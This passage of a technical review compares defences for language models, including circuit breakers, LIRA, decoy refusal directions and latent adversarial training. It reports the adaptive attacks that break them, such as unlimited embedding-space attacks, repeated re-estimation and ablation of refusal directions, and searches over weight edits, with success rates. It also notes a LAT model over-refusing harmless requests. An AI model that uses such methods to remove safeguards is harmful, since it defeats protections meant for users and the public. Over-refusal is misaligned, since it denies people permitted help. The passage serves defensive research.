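Detectors that use linear concept directions are also vulnerable to attackers who know how they work. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) report that such attackers succeeded 46.2% of the time on average against a detector with a previously reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings.

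### Circuit breakers

One of the 12 defences was circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024. This method disrupts the activations that lead to a harmful answer, rather than teaching the model a particular refusal. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) describe the training as lowering the cosine between the model's new and original activations on harmful material, while preserving its behaviour on harmless text. In the two-number example, moving the harmful prompt's activation from (4, 3) to (−3, 4) would bring the cosine to 0. The later layers then receive an activation unlike the one they learned to use, and the model may produce nonsense instead of a harmful answer.

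The method assumes that activations with a low cosine similarity lead to different behaviour. Easley and Farquhar built models in which this is false. Very different replies had activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99, while the same harmful reply in two contexts had cosine similarities approaching 0 or −1. They trained the models to have these properties, so the result shows that cosine similarity can be a poor measure of how similar the behaviour is, but not that it usually is.

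Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers with an embedding-space attack with no size limit, and reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral 7B and 9.6% on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found these figures suspiciously low, because unlimited attacks on continuous inputs had nearly always succeeded elsewhere. They improved the attack and ran it on the same two models. The table gives success rates in percent.

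| Attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Better search and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| Same, counting any of 20 replies | 100 | 100 |

The original test understated the risk for three reasons. Its search was very sensitive to the step size, so it could miss weaknesses. Its starting point also led the model to produce the agreeing opening that the attack targeted, followed by meaningless characters instead of an answer. Fixing these two problems required no extra computing. The test also didn't sample replies while the attack was running, as a real attacker could.

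Counting an attack as successful if any of 20 replies is judged harmful also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake, so Schwinn and Geisler checked samples by hand. They found one reply that the judge had wrongly labelled harmful, but other replies to the same request were harmful. Three of 20 replies that the judge had labelled harmless were harmful. The 100% figure is therefore probably not due to the judge's mistakes.

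The same attack also succeeded 100% of the time on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and an earlier Mistral 7B, none of which had circuit breakers. The retest refutes the claim of high robustness to this attack, but it can't show whether circuit breakers make a model any harder to attack, because the attack succeeds on every model. Schwinn and Geisler give no figures for the other models to match the 57.2% and 51.7%, which might have allowed a comparison. They recommend the unlimited attack as a sanity check, because a low success rate suggests that the test is faulty.

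### Limiting the attacker by degrees

Easley and Farquhar faced the same problem when they tested their own defence, latent instruction representation alignment (LIRA). LIRA trains a model to represent a harmful instruction as if it were a similar one that it already handles safely. Suppose a model refuses a plainly worded request $b$ but answers a disguised version $m$. Training then lowers

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid b)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid m)\big),$$

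averaged over the tokens of the refusal. Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the next-token probabilities of the original and the new model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. The training blocks weight updates that come directly from the reply's tokens, so the model has to change how it represents the instruction.

An adversarial version of LIRA alternates between training the middle layers to make harmful instructions look harmless and training the early layers to find new representations that get past the middle layers. Unlike LAT's adversary, which perturbs each prompt separately, this one changes weights that all prompts share, so it has to find weaknesses common to many prompts, and it must leave the model's ordinary behaviour intact.

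Unrestricted embedding-space attacks succeeded almost every time against every method Easley and Farquhar tested. Limiting the perturbation's length would not have helped much, because successful attacks barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings. Easley and Farquhar instead limited how much information the attacker could put into the embeddings. They made the attack ignore very small gradient entries, a restriction they call essential. They also varied the share of each embedding's entries that the attacker controlled, from 1/32 (112 of 3,584 entries in Gemma 2 9B) to all of them.

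The table shows success rates, in percent, for an attacker who controls every entry but still has to ignore small gradients.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 86.9 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 52.3 | 93.7 | 65.6 |
| LIRA | 18.1 | 75.0 | 40.6 |
| Adversarial LIRA | 9.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 |

This test shows differences that would not appear under an unlimited attack. Circuit breakers helped on two of the models but hardly at all on Gemma 2 9B. On that model, adversarial LIRA stopped more attacks when the attacker controlled every entry than circuit breakers did when the attacker controlled only 1/32 of them.

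Even a graded embedding test can fail to detect a defence's protection against typed attacks. On Gemma 2 9B, circuit breakers made almost no difference to embedding attacks, but they cut the success rate of a text search from 57.1% to 22.2%. The text search succeeded 19.0% of the time against LIRA and 1.5% against its adversarial version.

The rule about small gradients also makes the comparison harder to interpret. If a defence makes a model's gradients smaller, the attack ignores more of them, and the model looks more robust even if it is no safer. This resembles the fault that Athalye and colleagues found in image defences. Comparing the size of the gradients in each model would help rule out this explanation.

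Easley and Farquhar designed this test for their own defence and trained the circuit-breaker models themselves, so LIRA still needs a retest by someone else. Adversarial LIRA lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on the MMLU knowledge test by 5.9 points, though the two larger models lost almost nothing. Easley and Farquhar say that LIRA doesn't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

### Decoy directions

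An attacker must estimate the refusal direction before deleting it. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) try to spoil that estimate while leaving the refusal mechanism in place. They rewrite a few MLP neurons so that, when an activation has a positive component along the refusal direction, the neurons add a large vector at right angles to that direction. The attacker's estimate, the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then points mostly along this decoy vector.

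In the two-number example, the means differ by (3, 4), which has length 5 and points along the refusal direction. Suppose a decoy adds 20 × (0.8, −0.6) = (16, −12) to every harmful prompt. The attacker now finds a difference of (19, −8), whose cosine with the refusal direction is 0.24. Deleting this estimated direction from a pure refusal signal of length 5 would leave a refusal component of 4.7.

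Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound for an attacker who deletes the $k$ strongest directions in the difference between harmful and harmless activations. The largest cosine between the deleted directions and the refusal directions is at most

$$\frac{\rho_R}{\sigma_k - \rho},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th strongest decoy, $\rho$ is the size of everything else in the difference, and $\rho_R$ is the size of its refusal part. The bound applies when $\sigma_k$ is greater than $\rho$. In the example, it is 5/(20 − 5) = 0.33. Spreading the same total decoy strength over four directions leaves 10 for each, because the strengths add as squares. The bound then rises to 5/(10 − 5) = 1, which guarantees nothing.

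A small cosine alone doesn't show that refusal survives ablation. Even with a decoy, deleting a difference-in-means direction removes the average refusal difference at that layer. But the decoy can still protect a refusal signal that later layers add after the ablation removes the decoy. This may be why the decoys' placement matters. On Qwen3-8B, ablation succeeded 80% of the time when the decoys were inside the layers that produce refusal, and 35% when they came earlier.

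On Llama 3 8B, the edit lowered the average success rate of ordinary ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%. The model still answered 91.6% of harmless XSTest requests, down from 94.8%. The edit takes about two minutes on one GPU for each setting tried. The decoys have to respond non-linearly to the refusal signal. When Muhamed and colleagues tried a linear decoy or rotated the refusal direction, re-estimating the direction from the edited model raised the attack's success rate to 92% and 68%, respectively.

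An attacker who suspects a decoy can delete the first direction they find, estimate another from the altered model and delete both. Muhamed and colleagues repeated this for up to eight rounds on their own defence and on circuit breakers, ReFAT and RepBend, a related method that reshapes harmful activations during training. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe and the quality, from 1 to 10, of the model's answers to ordinary questions.

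| Llama 3 8B version | Unsafe: no attack | Unsafe: one round | Unsafe: worst round | Quality: one round | Quality: worst round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 73 | 73 (round 1) | 7.47 | 7.47 |
| Decoys | 6 | 0 | 65 (round 5) | 7.96 | 6.17 |
| Decoys, tuned further | 1 | 0 | 75 (round 8) | 7.83 | 2.95 |
| Circuit breakers | 32 | 0 | 75 (round 3) | 5.40 | 7.11 |
| ReFAT | 0 | 3 | 60 (round 7) | 2.46 | 3.46 |
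| RepBend | 0 | 4 | 58 (round 7) | 4.00 | 6.62 |

Re-estimation restored most of the attack's success. Against the main version of the decoys, the success rate rose from 0% to 65%, compared with 73% on the original model. The decoys still made the attack harder, since it needed five rounds and left the model giving worse answers. But all eight rounds take only about 15 to 20 minutes, so the extra work would not deter a determined attacker.

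After one round of ablation, some harmful requests may have failed because the attack had damaged the model, not because the model refused. That round cut the quality score of ReFAT's answers from 7.37 to 2.46 and that of circuit breakers from 7.73 to 5.40. With circuit breakers, the share of unsafe replies fell from 32% without an attack to 0% after one round, then returned to 32% in the second round as quality recovered. The decoy model kept its quality in the first round, so its 0% rate of unsafe replies is better evidence of refusal.

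Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that the attacker will remove refusal. He trains the model under simulated ablation to answer hazardous requests fluently but with a critical error, while preserving its normal behaviour without ablation. A harmless trial shows that training can link a behaviour to ablation. A model trained under simulated ablation to produce a marker phrase did so in 0.55% of replies before a real ablation and 99.98% afterwards. Without the simulation, the figures were 78.31% and 0.14%.

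For the main test, Russinovich computed a new attack from each defended model and confirmed that it worked before examining the answers, so as not to mistake a failed ablation for a successful defence. On seven of eight models, 51 to 90% of answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than on attacked models without the defence. An attacker who compared 64 answers to each request could still reconstruct a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more on some other models. The defence also fails if the original model is public, because the attacker can use that instead.

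### Retests of latent adversarial training

There appear to be few adaptive tests of LAT. Abbas and colleagues found that untargeted LAT gave Llama 2 7B no protection against its own refusal direction. They also compared directions from different layers. Layer 14 of 32 gave the most effective attack on the ordinary, embedding-trained and LAT models, so LAT had not forced an attacker to look for refusal in a different layer. Coalson and Hong recomputed the directions for targeted LAT models and found that they worked well on some and hardly at all on others.

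Muhamed and colleagues tested a public LAT version of Llama 3 8B. They used ordinary ablation and an automated search that tried 200 direction-based edits to the weights, and they report the most successful edit. The table shows attack success rates and compliance with harmless XSTest requests, in percent. The decoy row is for a simpler version than those in the eight-round test.

| Version | Ordinary ablation | Best of 200 edits | GCG | PAIR | XSTest compliance |
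|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 88.7 | 27.7 | 55.1 | 94.8 |
| LAT | 6.8 | 82.3 | 8.0 | 34.6 | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 30.6 | 30.0 | 60.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 3.8 | 32.1 | 95.6 |
| Decoys | 1.8 | 18.0 | 1.7 | 37.5 | 91.6 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 98.4 |

LAT resisted ordinary ablation, but the search raised the success rate from 6.8% to 82.3%, close to the rate for the original model. The edit it found changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too little for Muhamed and colleagues to flag the model as damaged. ReFAT failed in the same way, even though its training removes refusal directions. RepBend withstood the search but not the repeated re-estimation, so a defence that passes one adaptive test may still fail another.

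The low figure for LAT under ordinary ablation probably came from a weak attack. Muhamed and colleagues deleted a separate direction at each layer, which they argue is at least as strong as deleting one carefully chosen direction throughout the model. Coalson and Hong's result suggests it is weaker, since deleting one chosen direction succeeded 51.5% of the time on a targeted LAT version of the same model. But the two teams used different prompts and judges, and may have tested different LAT models.

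LAT still gave some protection against text attacks, reducing GCG's success rate from 27.7% to 8.0% and PAIR's from 55.1% to 34.6%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a much lower rate for PAIR, 3.3%, after their own version of the training. The LAT model in this test also answered only about a fifth of the harmless XSTest requests, so some of its resistance may have come from refusing too much.

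Muhamed and colleagues also trained LAT versions of five other models. Ordinary ablation never succeeded on the Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-8B or Gemma-2-9B versions, and succeeded 4.2% of the time on Mistral 7B and 59.2% on GLM-4-9B. But the Yi and Qwen3 versions scored only 1.00 and 2.35 out of 10 for answer quality and refused almost every borderline request. The Gemma version answered ordinary questions as well as the original but complied with only 51.2% of borderline requests. They tried only three to five training configurations for each model, so better-tuned LAT might do less damage. They left LAT out of the eight-round test, so its resistance to repeated re-estimation is unknown.
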